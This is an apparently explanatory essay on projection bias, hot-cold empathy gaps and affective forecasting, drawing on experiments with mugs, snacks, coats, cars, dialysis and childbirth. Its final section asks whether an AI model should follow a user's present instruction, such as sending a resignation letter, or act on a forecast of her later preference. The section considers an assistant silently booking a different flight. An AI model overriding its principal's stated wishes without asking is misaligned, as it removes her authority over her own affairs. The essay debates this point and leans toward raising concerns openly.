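Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, gave university mugs to 19 of 43 economics students at Cornell. On average the owners would not sell for less than $6.37, and the other students would not pay more than $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Both guesses lie between the guesser's own price and the true one, as the formula predicts. The owners' guess was 46 percent of the way from the true price to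 their own, and the buyers' guess was 44 percent. A $2 reward for an accurate guess made no significant difference. In a similar experiment with 61 students, those whose course had covered the endowment effect with a mug experiment like this one guessed no better than the rest.

These guesses are about other people, and they have another possible explanation. Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, found that people generally overestimate what others will pay for things, and argued that this contributes to results like these. *Why do we overestimate others' willingness to pay?* treats the tendency as having several causes, and examines beliefs about how well off other people are as one of them. The tendency could explain why the owners guessed too high, but it less easily explains why buyers underestimated what owners would ask.

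There is also evidence that people underestimate the price they will want for something once they own it. In a 1995 study by Loewenstein and Adler, 14 students at Carnegie Mellon University looked at a mug and predicted the lowest price they would accept for it once it was theirs. They predicted $3.73, but asked for $5.40 after the researchers gave them the mugs. At the University of Pittsburgh, 22 students predicted $3.27 and asked for $4.56. Students who had made no prediction asked for even more ($6.46 at Carnegie Mellon and $4.98 at Pittsburgh), perhaps because the others were trying to be consistent with their predictions. If so, the error is larger than the study measured.

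Van Boven and colleagues also tested people buying on someone else's behalf. They gave each of 26 students $10 to make a single offer on a mug for a client, and let them keep the change. The offers averaged $4.92, and owners accepted only 19 percent of them. An offer of $6.50 would have succeeded 62 percent of the time and earned the agents an average of $2.15, but they earned an average of 75 cents. In another version, agents who failed to get a deal thought the owner's greed was a more likely explanation than the owner's attachment to the mug.

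Putting agents in the same state helped. When the researchers first gave them a mug of their own, their average offer rose from $5.36 to $6.24. *Changing Places* (2013), by Van Boven, Loewenstein and two others, later built a general account on this idea. It proposes that people judge someone else's feelings by first imagining how they would feel in that person's situation and then adjusting for how the other person differs from them. If they mispredict their own feelings, that error carries over into their judgment of the other person's.

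### Why purchases that are hard to undo go wrong more often

Projection bias can lead people to buy too much or too little. Suppose a tent costs £240 and will last 100 days. Owning it is worth £2 a day to a woman on average, or £200 in total, so she should not buy it. But her enthusiasm for camping varies with the weather, and on a sunny day she values the tent at £4 a day. If α, the weight she gives to her current feelings, is 0.4, she predicts that the tent will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = £2.80 a day, or £280 in total, and she buys it. On a wet day she values it at £1 a day and predicts a total of £160, so she would turn down even a £180 tent, which would be worth buying.

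Because she can usually come back, she is more likely to buy a tent she shouldn't than to go without one she should have bought. With only one chance to buy, the two mistakes would be about equally likely. If she wrongly turns down a good tent on a wet day, she can buy it the next week, but if she wrongly buys a bad one on a sunny day, she already owns it. In the example, a person without the bias would never buy the tent, but she buys it as soon as her enthusiasm reaches £3. If that happens on one day in ten, there is a 52 percent chance that she has bought the tent after looking at it on seven separate days, and a 96 percent chance after thirty.

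Loewenstein and colleagues prove the general version of this result. The biased buyer always buys when she should, but sometimes also buys when she shouldn't, because one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough. They think the same reasoning applies to marriage proposals and to things people say in a rage. It also applies to resigning, because the woman who doesn't send her letter this Monday can send it any other Monday, but may not be able to take it back once she has sent it. If she considers resigning after every bad week, whether she does will probably depend on how she feels after the worst week of the year.

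Sellers have an incentive to exploit the bias by creating excitement and making it easy to buy quickly. Loewenstein and colleagues mention mood-inducing music, one-click shopping, and health clubs that sell a year's membership to someone who is keen on exercise that day. In a study of three New England clubs, members on flat monthly contracts paid about $17 a visit and members on yearly contracts about $15, when they could have paid $10 a visit. Della Vigna and Malmendier, who did the study, thought members had overestimated their own self-control. Projection bias is another possible explanation, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the prices alone.

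Many American states have laws that let consumers cancel certain purchases within a few days. On this theory, the laws give buyers a chance to reconsider in a calmer state and give salespeople less reason to excite them, since the goods may be returned. But a right to return goods protects buyers less than it seems to, because people do not foresee that they will become attached to a thing once they have it at home.

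### Coats, convertibles and the weather

Mugs and snacks are minor purchases, and people might be more careful when spending their own money. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied catalogue orders of cold-weather items. A coat ordered today will arrive some days later and be useful for several winters, so the temperature on the day of ordering should hardly matter. If people project their present chill onto the rest of the winter, those who order on a very cold day will more often find that they don't want the item and return it. Conlin and colleagues estimate that a 30°F (about 17°C) drop in the order-day temperature raises the probability of a return by 3.95 percent.

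The rise in returns is small for such a large difference in temperature, but the bias itself need not be small, since most people who slightly regret buying a coat will keep it. They also fitted the projection bias model directly to the orders and returns and estimated α at roughly a third to a half, not far from the rough figures for snacks and mugs.

Weather seems to affect even purchases as expensive and long-lasting as cars. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, used records of more than 40 million US vehicle transactions. They found that when the weather was 10°F warmer than normal for the place and season, convertibles' share of sales rose by about 2.7 percent. A snowstorm of about ten inches raised the share of four-wheel-drive vehicles by about 6 percent over the next two or three weeks. These are relative changes, so if convertibles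 were normally 2 percent of sales, they would be about 2.05 percent in a warm week. Few buyers are swayed, but it is hard to see why any should be, since they will drive the car through several summers and winters.

Busse and colleagues considered a range of sensible reasons why weather might affect the timing of a purchase and concluded that none could fully account for the pattern. For example, it is more pleasant to test a convertible on a warm day, and someone whose car has just got stuck in the snow has learned something about her needs.

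A harder objection is that the weather merely draws attention to certain features, an effect economists call salience. On a sunny day a shopper notices the folding roof and gives it too much weight, even if she correctly predicts how much she will enjoy it in November. Busse and colleagues regard projection bias and salience as the two main psychological explanations, and the sales records fit both. So do the catalogue returns, because a person who bought a coat with her attention fixed on its warmth would also be more likely to regret it. *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* reports that customers of an outdoor cinema bought advance tickets according to the weather at the time of purchase, although good forecasts for the day of the film were available. This result fits both explanations too, as well as a simple habit of expecting today's weather to continue.

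One way to separate projection bias from salience is to ask people for the forecast itself. If the shopper is only paying attention to the wrong thing, she should answer accurately when asked how much she will enjoy an open roof on an ordinary day in November, because the question directs her attention to November. If she is projecting, her answer will still be too high. Sales records cannot show this, but the laboratory studies come closer. The students who underestimated their own selling price for a mug were answering a direct question about how they would value it as its owner. In the snack study, the researchers told people exactly when the snack would arrive, which at least prompted them to think about that time, and current hunger still affected their choice. These studies give us reason to believe that projection bias exists apart from salience, but the field studies don't show how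 much of the weather effect it explains.

### Projection bias and present bias

Present bias also makes people change their plans, but it doesn't require them to mispredict their feelings. As Loewenstein and colleagues put it, the true preferences of a person with present bias are inconsistent over time, and she can know this. A person with projection bias has consistent preferences but mispredicts them, and she can't be aware of the mistake while she is making it. She may still know that she generally makes it, like shoppers who avoid the supermarket when they are hungry.

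The snack study contains evidence of both projection bias and present bias. The effect of current hunger on a choice for next week must be projection bias or something like it, since nobody was going to eat anything at the time of choosing. The evidence of present bias comes from people who were full both when they chose and when the snack came. They had no change of appetite to mispredict, but the proportion choosing something unhealthy rose from 26 percent in advance to 70 percent when the snack came.

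Read and van Leeuwen explain this rise with the same β as in the example of the unpleasant work, and with made-up numbers. Suppose an apple gives 25 units of pleasure when eaten and 200 in later benefits, and a chocolate bar gives 100 and 100. With β at 0.5 and no other discounting, someone choosing what to eat now values the apple at 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the chocolate at 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, and takes the chocolate. If she chooses a week ahead, the pleasure is also in the future, so she halves it too and gets 112.5 for the apple and 100 for the chocolate, which switches her choice to the apple without her having mispredicted anything.

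They say that for this reason they did not define the gap as the difference between the choice made ahead and the choice made on the day. That would have mixed the two effects and made the prediction error look much bigger than it was. They compare people who choose fruit in advance with smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette and know exactly how much they want to smoke.

The size of this second effect varies. In Amsterdam, about 70 percent of the people who had picked fruit changed their choice on the day. *Making snack food choices* (Medical Xpress, 2008) reported a later Dutch experiment in which about half the participants chose an apple or banana a week ahead, and 27 percent then switched to a candy bar or waffle.

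In 2019, Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a study that used unpleasant tasks to separate the two biases more carefully. Over several weeks, about a hundred people decided how many rows of blurred Greek letters they would transcribe, at various rates of pay, either that day or on later dates. They signed up for 10 to 12 percent less work for the same day than for any later date, which corresponds to a β of about 0.83. When they predicted their own future choices, they showed little awareness of this tendency.

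Each session also included a compulsory batch of the same work, and participants made some choices before it and others after it. After the batch, they were less willing to sign up for work, even on later dates. Present bias cannot explain this, because it would not make people treat a day next week differently after ten tasks than before them. People would behave this way if being tired now made them expect to be somewhat tired next week. The batch may also have reminded them how dull the work was, but that is less plausible after several sessions of it.

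Savings could also help distinguish projection bias from present bias, although Loewenstein and colleagues offer this only as a prediction of their model. People who get used to a higher standard of living will want to spend more than they had planned, so both biases predict that people whose wealth is growing will save less than they intended. When wealth is falling, present bias still predicts that people will save too little, but projection bias predicts that they will save more than they intended because they do not foresee how much they will adjust to having less.

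The two biases also lead people to ask for different things. Someone who knows she has present bias may ask an assistant to hold her to a plan, but someone with projection bias would see no point in asking, because she does not expect to feel differently later.

### Hot and cold states

The economist George Loewenstein set out the idea of the hot-cold empathy gap in a 1996 paper, *Out of Control*, and applied it to medical decisions in 2005. The idea concerns what he called visceral states, which include hunger, thirst, pain, craving, sexual desire, fear and anger. Someone in such a state is "hot", and otherwise "cold". People in a cold state underestimate how strongly a hot one will affect what they want and do, and people in a hot state underestimate how differently they will see things when it has passed. He used the word empathy because the difficulty resembles that of imagining what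 another person feels.

A hot-cold empathy gap is projection bias in which the changing state is a bodily or emotional drive. The snack study fits both descriptions, but the mug study shows only projection bias, since owning a mug is hardly a drive. Curiosity is a borderline case. Loewenstein and two colleagues offered people a choice between a chocolate bar and the answers to a geography quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried them and wanted to know the answers.

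The best-known experiments on hot states concern sexual arousal. In one from 1997, Loewenstein, Nagin and Paternoster showed male undergraduates either arousing or neutral photographs. The students then read an account of a date who suddenly asks to stop, and said how likely they would be to become sexually aggressive. The aroused men put the likelihood at 70 percent and the others at 50 percent. Loewenstein and colleagues point out in the 2000 draft that this shows projection bias only if the true likelihood is above 70 percent. Nobody could measure that, so the unaroused men may have been right about themselves.

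In 2006, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein asked 35 male students in Berkeley questions about sex, either in an ordinary state or while aroused. The men answered on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they did not know, they averaged 88 in the ordinary state and 69 when aroused. When asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date had said no, they averaged 20 in the ordinary state and 45 when aroused. Some men may have guessed what the researchers expected, and the study did not observe their behavior. Roland Imhoff and Alexander Schmidt reported in 2014 that arousal made both men's and women's answers less restrained, but only on sexual questions. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly reliable, but a sample of 35 students is too small to establish its size.

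In a 2008 study of 98 smokers, Michael Sayette and colleagues came closer to testing a forecast against what then happened. Some of the smokers, while not craving a cigarette, predicted how much money they would want for delaying smoking by five minutes at a later session, when they would be craving. At that session they wanted more than they had predicted. Smokers who made the prediction while craving did not underestimate the amount, but they didn't necessarily know themselves better, since they only had to report how they already felt. The payments were small and the delay was short, so the study is weak evidence of how well smokers predict whether they will manage to quit.

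Other evidence on this, from smokers' forecasts, is suggestive. Among American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 percent thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42 percent were. Loewenstein and colleagues cite these figures but suspect that part of the error is optimism about willpower. Heavy smokers, who already knew what craving was like, were also too optimistic, since 68 percent expected to still be smoking and 80 percent still smoked at least half a pack a day.

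Pain is probably the hot state that people find hardest to imagine when they are in a cold one. Read and Loewenstein found that people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Childbirth is a more consequential example. In a 1984 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 women about anaesthesia a month before the birth, during early labour, during active labour and a month afterwards. Before the birth and in early labour, most preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour their preference shifted towards relieving the pain, and a month after the birth it had shifted back.

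Christensen-Szalanski explained the pattern by the way people discount the future, which is closer to present bias than to a failure to foresee the pain. On this account, a woman could know just how bad labour would be and still care more about relief during labour than she had beforehand. The shift back a month later fits either explanation, because by then she was out of pain and the birth was over. If experienced mothers, who know the pain, changed their minds less than first-time mothers, that would be evidence of misprediction, but a study of 18 women is far too small to test this. The study also can't settle which of a woman's answers her doctor should follow, because that is a question about authority rather than forecasting.

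Hot-to-cold errors have had less attention. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people spend little time in hot states and are then too absorbed in the present to make many decisions about the future, though they give marriage as one example of such a decision. Giordano and colleagues studied heroin addicts who came to a clinic for regular doses of buprenorphine, a substitute drug. Each patient chose between extra buprenorphine and extra cash at a visit five days later. Those who chose just before their regular dose valued the extra dose almost twice as much as those who chose just after it. Since the visit was five days away for everyone, the difference must come from how they felt when they chose, though the experiment does not show which group was closer to what the patients would want at that visit.

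Some states change within the period a person is planning for. In a study of 168 cancer patients in hospital for end-of-life care, will to live, measured on a 100-point scale, varied by an average of 30 percent over 12 hours and by more than 60 percent over 30 days. A decision such a patient made about the next month would have depended a good deal on the hour they were asked.

A resignation written in anger is also a hot-to-cold decision. None of these experiments tested anger at work or followed people for as long as three months, so the α of a third to a half found repeatedly for snacks, mugs and coats may not apply to the woman's case. The bias also doesn't mean she is wrong to want to leave. By Monday, when she has calmed down, she may make the opposite error and underestimate how much the next bad week will hurt.

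## When a later preference shows a mistake and when it shows a change

By June the woman may wish she had never sent the letter. Impact bias or projection bias could be the cause, but her regret alone does not show this. People come to wish they had asked for something else for at least five reasons, and she could say "I wish I had stayed" for any of them.

| Reason for the later wish | How it might look in June |
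|---|---|
| A false belief about the facts | She expected to find work by summer, but firms in her field had already stopped hiring. |
| A wrong forecast of feeling | She has the new job she expected, and is barely happier than before. |
| A change of taste or values | She left to have her evenings free for painting, and has since lost interest in it, as she would have done in the old job. |
| Present bias | She still thinks leaving was right in the long run, but now that the months without a salary are here, the missing money counts for more than it did from a distance. |
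| A change produced by the outcome | Months without work have made her cautious, and the cautious person she has become would not have taken the risk. |

### Would a correct forecast have changed the request?

A rough test is to imagine that she had received and believed a correct forecast on Friday night, and to ask whether she would still have told the assistant to send the letter. If not, her stated intention contained a mistake. Otherwise, her regret in June has some other source.

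"Correct" has to mean having the right odds, not knowing the outcome in advance. Suppose she knew there was a one-in-four chance of finding nothing by summer, accepted that risk, and found nothing. She wouldn't have gone ahead if she had known the outcome, but most people wouldn't insure their houses either if they knew whether they would need to make a claim. Her bad luck doesn't make her request any worse.

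A false belief is the easiest case to judge. If the assistant had told her about the hiring freeze, she would probably have waited, so the request was a mistake. If she would have left anyway because she could not bear her manager, the request did not depend on the false belief.

A wrong forecast of feeling works the same way, but how much the feeling mattered to her complicates the case. A separate section below covers this.

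The test treats even an unforeseen change of taste as a mistake. That seems right, since projection bias is the failure to foresee such changes. Had she known on Friday that she would lose interest in painting, she would have lost her reason for wanting free evenings, and might have stayed. The philosopher Derek Parfit described desires like hers as conditional on their own persistence, because a person wants them satisfied only while she has them.

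Values are often not conditional in this way. Suppose she is resigning over the false accounts, and the forecast is that in a year she will think her scruple foolish. She could reply that she would be sorry to become such a person, and still send the letter. Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is a young Russian nobleman who means to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. He correctly forecasts his later preference, and the forecast makes him more determined. By the test he makes no mistake, though the test does not settle whether his wife should keep her promise when he is fifty.

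With present bias, the answer depends on when someone applies the test. The woman may know on Friday how much a month without pay will hurt, so a correct forecast would not change her request. In June she also knows the facts, and would take the salary. Neither preference rests on an error about the world or her feelings, so the test gives no reason to favor either one. The test does catch the mistake of not knowing that one will waver. Someone who learns this about herself might ask the assistant to hold her to her plan.

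The test works worst when the outcome changes the person. Suppose that if she resigns, she will find work at a small charity, come to care little about money and be glad she left. If she stays, she will be promoted, come to enjoy responsibility and be glad she stayed. Both forecasts are correct, and each supports the option it describes. It could also be that she would regret whichever option she chose. In either case, her later preference is partly a product of the choice it is being used to evaluate. An AI that can influence what its principal comes to prefer has a worse version of this problem.

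In practice, nobody can rerun Friday night with a better forecast, and if someone later asks her whether one would have stopped her, her answer will reflect her tastes and knowledge in June. A person can also believe a forecast without giving it enough weight, especially when angry.

### A wrong forecast and a right choice

The woman expected leaving to raise her happiness by 3 points, and it raised it by 1. Whether that error made her request a mistake depends on her other reasons. Let R be the net weight, in the same points, of everything else that matters to her in the decision, and suppose she resigns if the expected gain in happiness plus R is above zero. If R is −2, because of the salary she gives up, she expects a total of 3 − 2 = 1 and resigns, but the true total is 1 − 2 = −1, so she should have stayed. If R is −0.5, both totals are positive, and resigning was right even though she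 expected three times the actual gain. If R is +2, because of the accounts, leaving would have been right even if it had made her slightly less happy. The wrong forecast changes her decision only when R is between −3 and −1.

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tried to measure how much R counts in real decisions. They put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell. Some people said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied, while others answered only one of these questions. Both answers concern the same moment, so a gap between them must come from something other than expected happiness, and not from a forecast that turned out wrong.

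Among people who said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. The disagreements ran in a consistent direction. One scenario offered a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night, or one paying $140,000 with six. Among students who expected a difference in happiness, 23 percent thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and 1 percent did the reverse. In the national sample, the figures were 7 and 1 percent. When the choice was between following an interest and a more practical career, 35 percent of the students expected to be happier following the interest but chose the career, and 3 percent did the reverse. The researchers included a choice between an apple and an orange as a check, and there the answers disagreed only 5 percent of the time, with no clear direction.

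The students also rated how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in their choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 41 percent. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 in the strength of the choice. The corresponding rises were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

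On this evidence, happiness is by far the largest single consideration, and in the apple choice it is nearly the only one. Other considerations matter more in the kinds of decisions students had named as important than in the apple choice. In the choice between interest and career, happiness alone accounted for only 24 percent of the variation, and adding the other aspects raised that to 37 percent. A resignation is more like that choice than like the apple choice.

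Some psychologists would call the disagreements mistakes. Christopher Hsee and others have argued that people making choices give too little weight to how they will feel and too much weight to numerical factors such as pay. When Benjamin and colleagues asked their students, only 7 percent said that any such disagreements in their answers were mistakes, but 23 percent thought they would regret them. The 7 percent is weak evidence, since people tend to defend answers they have just given. The 23 percent suggests that some people foresee regret and choose the same option anyway, as Parfit's nobleman does.

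One limit of the method is that choosing a $140,000 job on a questionnaire has no consequences. Answering both questions together may also have encouraged people to treat them as different. When different people answered each question, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. And in 28 percent of cases people said they would choose one option but would want themselves to choose the other, so even a stated choice may not settle what someone wants.

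### Life on dialysis

Chronic illness is a hard case because the later preference is so different from the earlier one and its cause is so hard to establish. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, non-patients rated quality of life on dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. A healthy person who tells her family she would never want dialysis may be relying on something like the lower estimate.

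One explanation is that healthy people forecast badly because they do not foresee adaptation, which would make the healthy person's refusal a mistake. Another is that patients live no better than healthy people imagine but use the scale differently, giving 0.56 to a life they would once have rated 0.39. In that case her forecast would not be wrong. A third is that illness changed what patients care about, so their later preference would reflect a change produced by the outcome.

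*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 dialysis patients in Michigan with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. Each participant carried a palmtop computer for a week. It beeped at random moments, about every 90 minutes for most participants, and they rated their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). At the end they recalled the week and estimated their mood under other circumstances.

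| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Same week, recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The difference between 0.70 and 0.83 was not statistically significant. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.23, so patients may be a little less happy, but probably not much. Healthy people imagined a far worse mood, negative rather than positive, and affective forecasts rarely get the sign wrong. Because mood was recorded from moment to moment, it is unlikely that patients were exaggerating their happiness to their doctors or remembering only their better hours.

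Patients also made a mistake. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if their kidneys had never failed, well above what healthy people recorded. They had presumably all been healthy once, so experiencing both health and kidney failure did not give them an accurate comparison.

Riis and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may still have used the scale differently, so that a patient's "slightly pleasant" might be a healthy person's "neutral". They doubt it, partly because an earlier study by Jonathan Baron and others found that defining the points of the scale more precisely widened the gap between patients and non-patients. If differences in scale use explained the gap, it should have narrowed.

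Rankings offer another way to check whether patients rate their illness higher only because they use the scale differently. In *Are They Really That Happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues surveyed 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated 25 conditions from 0 to 100, including dandruff, a long commute, a bad marriage and paralysis from the neck down. Patients rated their own disease higher than people without it did, and also ranked it higher among the 25 conditions. Using higher numbers for everything would not have changed the order, and patients did not use the scale differently overall. The difference in ratings was clear for diabetes but much smaller for lung disease. A higher ranking could also reflect caring about different things rather than feeling better. Someone who has come to value walking less and prayer more would rank lung disease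 higher too.

The evidence for shifting scales comes largely from patients' own reports. *Response shifting* reviews 14 interview-based studies, and in ten of them the researchers interpreted some findings as signs that patients had changed their standard. Patients compared themselves with people in poorer health, and many lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. This evidence is hard to classify because lowering expectations may make people happier as well as lead them to give higher ratings. Healthy people's standards also shift. According to Lacey and colleagues, older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* treats this as a general problem, since anyone rating their life has to decide which possible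 lives belong at the top of the scale.

Following the same people over time removes the objection that patients and non-patients differed to begin with. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel did this in 2001 with people waiting for a kidney transplant. As Loewenstein and colleagues report it, the patients predicted their quality of life in a year with and without a transplant, and a year later rated their actual quality of life. Those who had received a kidney rated it lower than they had predicted, and those still waiting rated it higher. General optimism or gloom does not easily explain errors in both directions. A study of people awaiting HIV test results found a similar pattern.

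Comparing one person's ratings over time does not remove the scale problem, because that person's standard can change in a year. In a later transplant study by Dylan Smith and others, summarised in Coleman's *Affective forecasting* (2022), patients expected to gain about 25 points on a 100-point scale and reported gaining 15. They also remembered their life before the operation as much worse than they had rated it at the time. If their memory was wrong, they had overestimated the gain. But if good health had shown them how bad dialysis was, their old ratings were too high by the new standard, the true gain was more than 15 points, and the forecast may have been about right. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* raises the same difficulty for patients who report less improvement after surgery than they expected.

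The most useful evidence comes from attempts to correct the forecast. When Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson got non-patients to think more carefully about how people adapt, their estimates moved closer to patients' own ratings. This comes close to the test described earlier in this section, which gives healthy people better information and checks whether their answers change. A shift in how patients use the scale can't explain the result, because the people who changed their answers were not patients. Prompting non-patients to think about the rest of a patient's life, the usual remedy for focalism, did not help and if anything lowered their estimates.

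Most of the gap therefore probably comes from people mispredicting how they will adapt. Some of it comes from how people use rating scales, and an unknown amount comes from changed values. But people can change their rating of life with an illness without changing their decision about treatment. Someone who accepts that dialysis patients are in a good mood most of the time could still refuse dialysis because she minds being tied to a machine three times a week.

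Mood after an event can also be a poor guide to what to choose. Coleman cites a study of people whose bowel surgery left them with an external bag. Those who could have the operation reversed were less satisfied with life than those who could not, presumably because hope kept them from adapting, but hardly anyone would choose the permanent operation for that reason.

### Experiences that change the person

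The dialysis studies treat ignorance of a life one has not lived as an error that better information can reduce. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some experiences, no amount of information can remove that ignorance in advance. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, such as the taste of durian, and personally transformative if it changes what she most cares about. She thinks becoming a parent is often both, and that becoming a vampire would be too.

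Paul starts from the ordinary picture of a careful decision, in which a person imagines each outcome, judges how good it would be for her, allows for how likely it is, and picks the best option. With a first child, much of the value lies in what it is like to be that child's parent. She cannot know this beforehand, so she has no value to put into the calculation. Even if she had one, parenthood may replace the preferences she is using to judge it, and the ordinary picture includes no rule for whether the old preferences or the new ones should count. Paul proposes that people can still choose rationally if they choose for the sake of discovery, by asking whether they want to find out what that life is like and who they would become.

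Richard Pettigrew raises one of the main objections to this. He argues that a person does not need to know how much she will value parenthood, only how likely each possibility is, just as she can insure a house without knowing whether it will burn. She can estimate those likelihoods from other people's experience. The dialysis results support him, at least about mood. A healthy person who used the patients' average would forecast a mood of 0.70, while one who relied on imagination would forecast −0.38.

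Paul replies that people want to choose their lives from their own perspective, and that they give this up if they leave such a decision to statistics. With the sociologist Kieran Healy, she also points out that the statistics come from people whom the experience has already changed. Parents may say they are glad because parenthood was good for the people they used to be, or because it made them into people who like being parents. This reply is stronger than her appeal to authenticity, and surveys of parents cannot easily distinguish the two explanations. Pettigrew seems right that other people's reports can improve a forecast of how one will feel, but they do not settle whether a feeling produced by a choice should determine that choice.

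Most resignations are nowhere near this. The woman has probably changed jobs before and knows roughly what it is like. If she were leaving to enter a convent, the assistant could tell her how satisfied nuns are, but she could reasonably doubt that their satisfaction predicted her own.

### Which later moment would count

Later judgement has the clear advantage that the person has been through the experience. But in a 1993 experiment by Kahneman, Fredrickson and two colleagues, most people who had been through two painful experiences chose to repeat the worse one. In one trial, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. When they later chose which trial to repeat, about two thirds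 chose the longer one.

The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. The volunteers seem to have judged each trial by its worst and final moments, a tendency called the peak-end rule, and the extra half-minute improved the ending. The colonoscopy patients who remembered a longer procedure more favourably showed the same pattern. The rule is less reliable for longer and more varied experiences. In a 2008 study of holidays by Kemp, Burt and Furneaux, it was not an especially good predictor of how happy people remembered being.

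The test for mistakes applies to these later preferences too. If someone had told the volunteers that the long trial was the short one plus an extra half minute of pain, many would presumably have chosen differently, so their preference rested on an error about the past. Others might have kept their preference, because a better ending can matter to people for its own sake, as it does in a story. Healthy people in the dialysis study also remembered their week as worse than they had recorded it, without any dramatic ending to mislead them.

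People's memories can be wrong, and their feelings can also keep changing, so the answer can depend on which later moment counts. The woman may be relieved on Monday, frightened in the first month without pay, regretful in June and indifferent in three years. The women in the childbirth study changed their minds about anaesthesia twice within about two months.

An early judgement reflects a reaction that may soon fade, such as initial enthusiasm for a new job. A late one draws on more information about how things turned out, but it relies more on memory, and the outcome has had longer to change the person making it. An average over the whole period avoids picking a single moment, but it suits feelings better than judgements about whether the decision was right. If a person was glad of a decision for two years and sorry for one, it isn't obvious what it would mean to say that she stands by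 it "on average".

It seems reasonable to wait until a person's view has stopped changing, but how long that takes depends on the event. The dialysis patients had all been on treatment for at least three months, and their mood was unrelated to how many years they had been on it, which suggests that most of the adapting happened early. In the British survey, people who moved down the occupational ladder were still dissatisfied several years later. The woman could partly settle how long to wait by saying on Friday night whether she is leaving for the sake of the next few months or the next ten years. If it is ten years, her regret in June does not yet show whether she got what she wanted.

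## Whether present intentions or later preferences should guide an AI

Suppose that on Friday night the woman's assistant has good evidence that by June she will wish she had stayed. Intent alignment does not settle whether the assistant should still send the letter on Monday. Philosophers and economists have argued about the same question for decades, usually about a doctor, a spouse or a government rather than an AI.

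### The case for the stated intention

The argument for sending the letter has three premises.

1. People have authority over their own affairs, including the right to make mistakes.
2. An assistant can ask about a present intention and check that it has understood it. It cannot do this with a preference that does not exist yet.
3. An assistant that acts on its own forecast of what someone will want puts its judgement in place of hers.

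If these are right, the assistant should do what she now says she wants.

The strength of the first premise depends on why people have this authority. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1986) considers two answers. On the evidentiary view, we respect people's decisions because they usually know their own interests best. On the integrity view, we respect those decisions because people are responsible for shaping their own lives according to their character and convictions. Dworkin prefers the integrity view because we also let people act against what they themselves think is good for them. For example, we let people smoke even when they wish they didn't, and we let patients refuse treatment so that someone else can have it.

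Research on affective forecasting weakens the evidentiary view but has little effect on the integrity view. If the woman's authority rested on her skill at predicting her feelings, the assistant could take over the decision as soon as it predicted them better, which may not be hard. On the integrity view she would still keep her authority, just as a smoker keeps the authority to decide whether to smoke even though his doctor knows far more about lungs.

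The best objection is that following a request to the letter may defeat its purpose. Suppose a man asks an AI to book the 6 a.m. flight home on Sunday so that he can spend the afternoon with his children. He has taken that flight four times this year, and each time he got up at three, slept through the afternoon and said he would never do it again. Booking the flight does what he asked but defeats his reason for asking, and it is hard to see how respecting his authority over his own life requires that.

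The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* (2008) with the economist Richard Thaler, would call correcting the man a paternalism of means rather than ends. Sunstein's *"Better Off, As Judged By Themselves"* (2017) gives the example of a GPS device, which finds a better route than the driver would, to a destination she chooses.

The objection is strongest when the purpose is clear and the request is only a means to it. The resignation is less clear, because the woman may want to leave in order to feel better or may want to leave for its own sake. A driver can also ignore the GPS, whereas a man whose assistant quietly books a later flight may not find out until Sunday. So the assistant has good reason to mention the four bad Sundays, but much weaker reason to choose a different flight without asking.

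One objection to the second premise is that a thing does not matter more because it is easier to check. Present intentions are also less settled than they look. The assistant could ask her on Friday and again on Monday, get two different answers, and have to choose between them. Later preferences are not completely hidden either, since her reactions to her last two job changes are some evidence of how she will react to this one. Still, there is an important difference, because she can correct the assistant's misunderstanding of what she wants now before anything happens, whereas nobody can correct its idea of what she will want in June until June.

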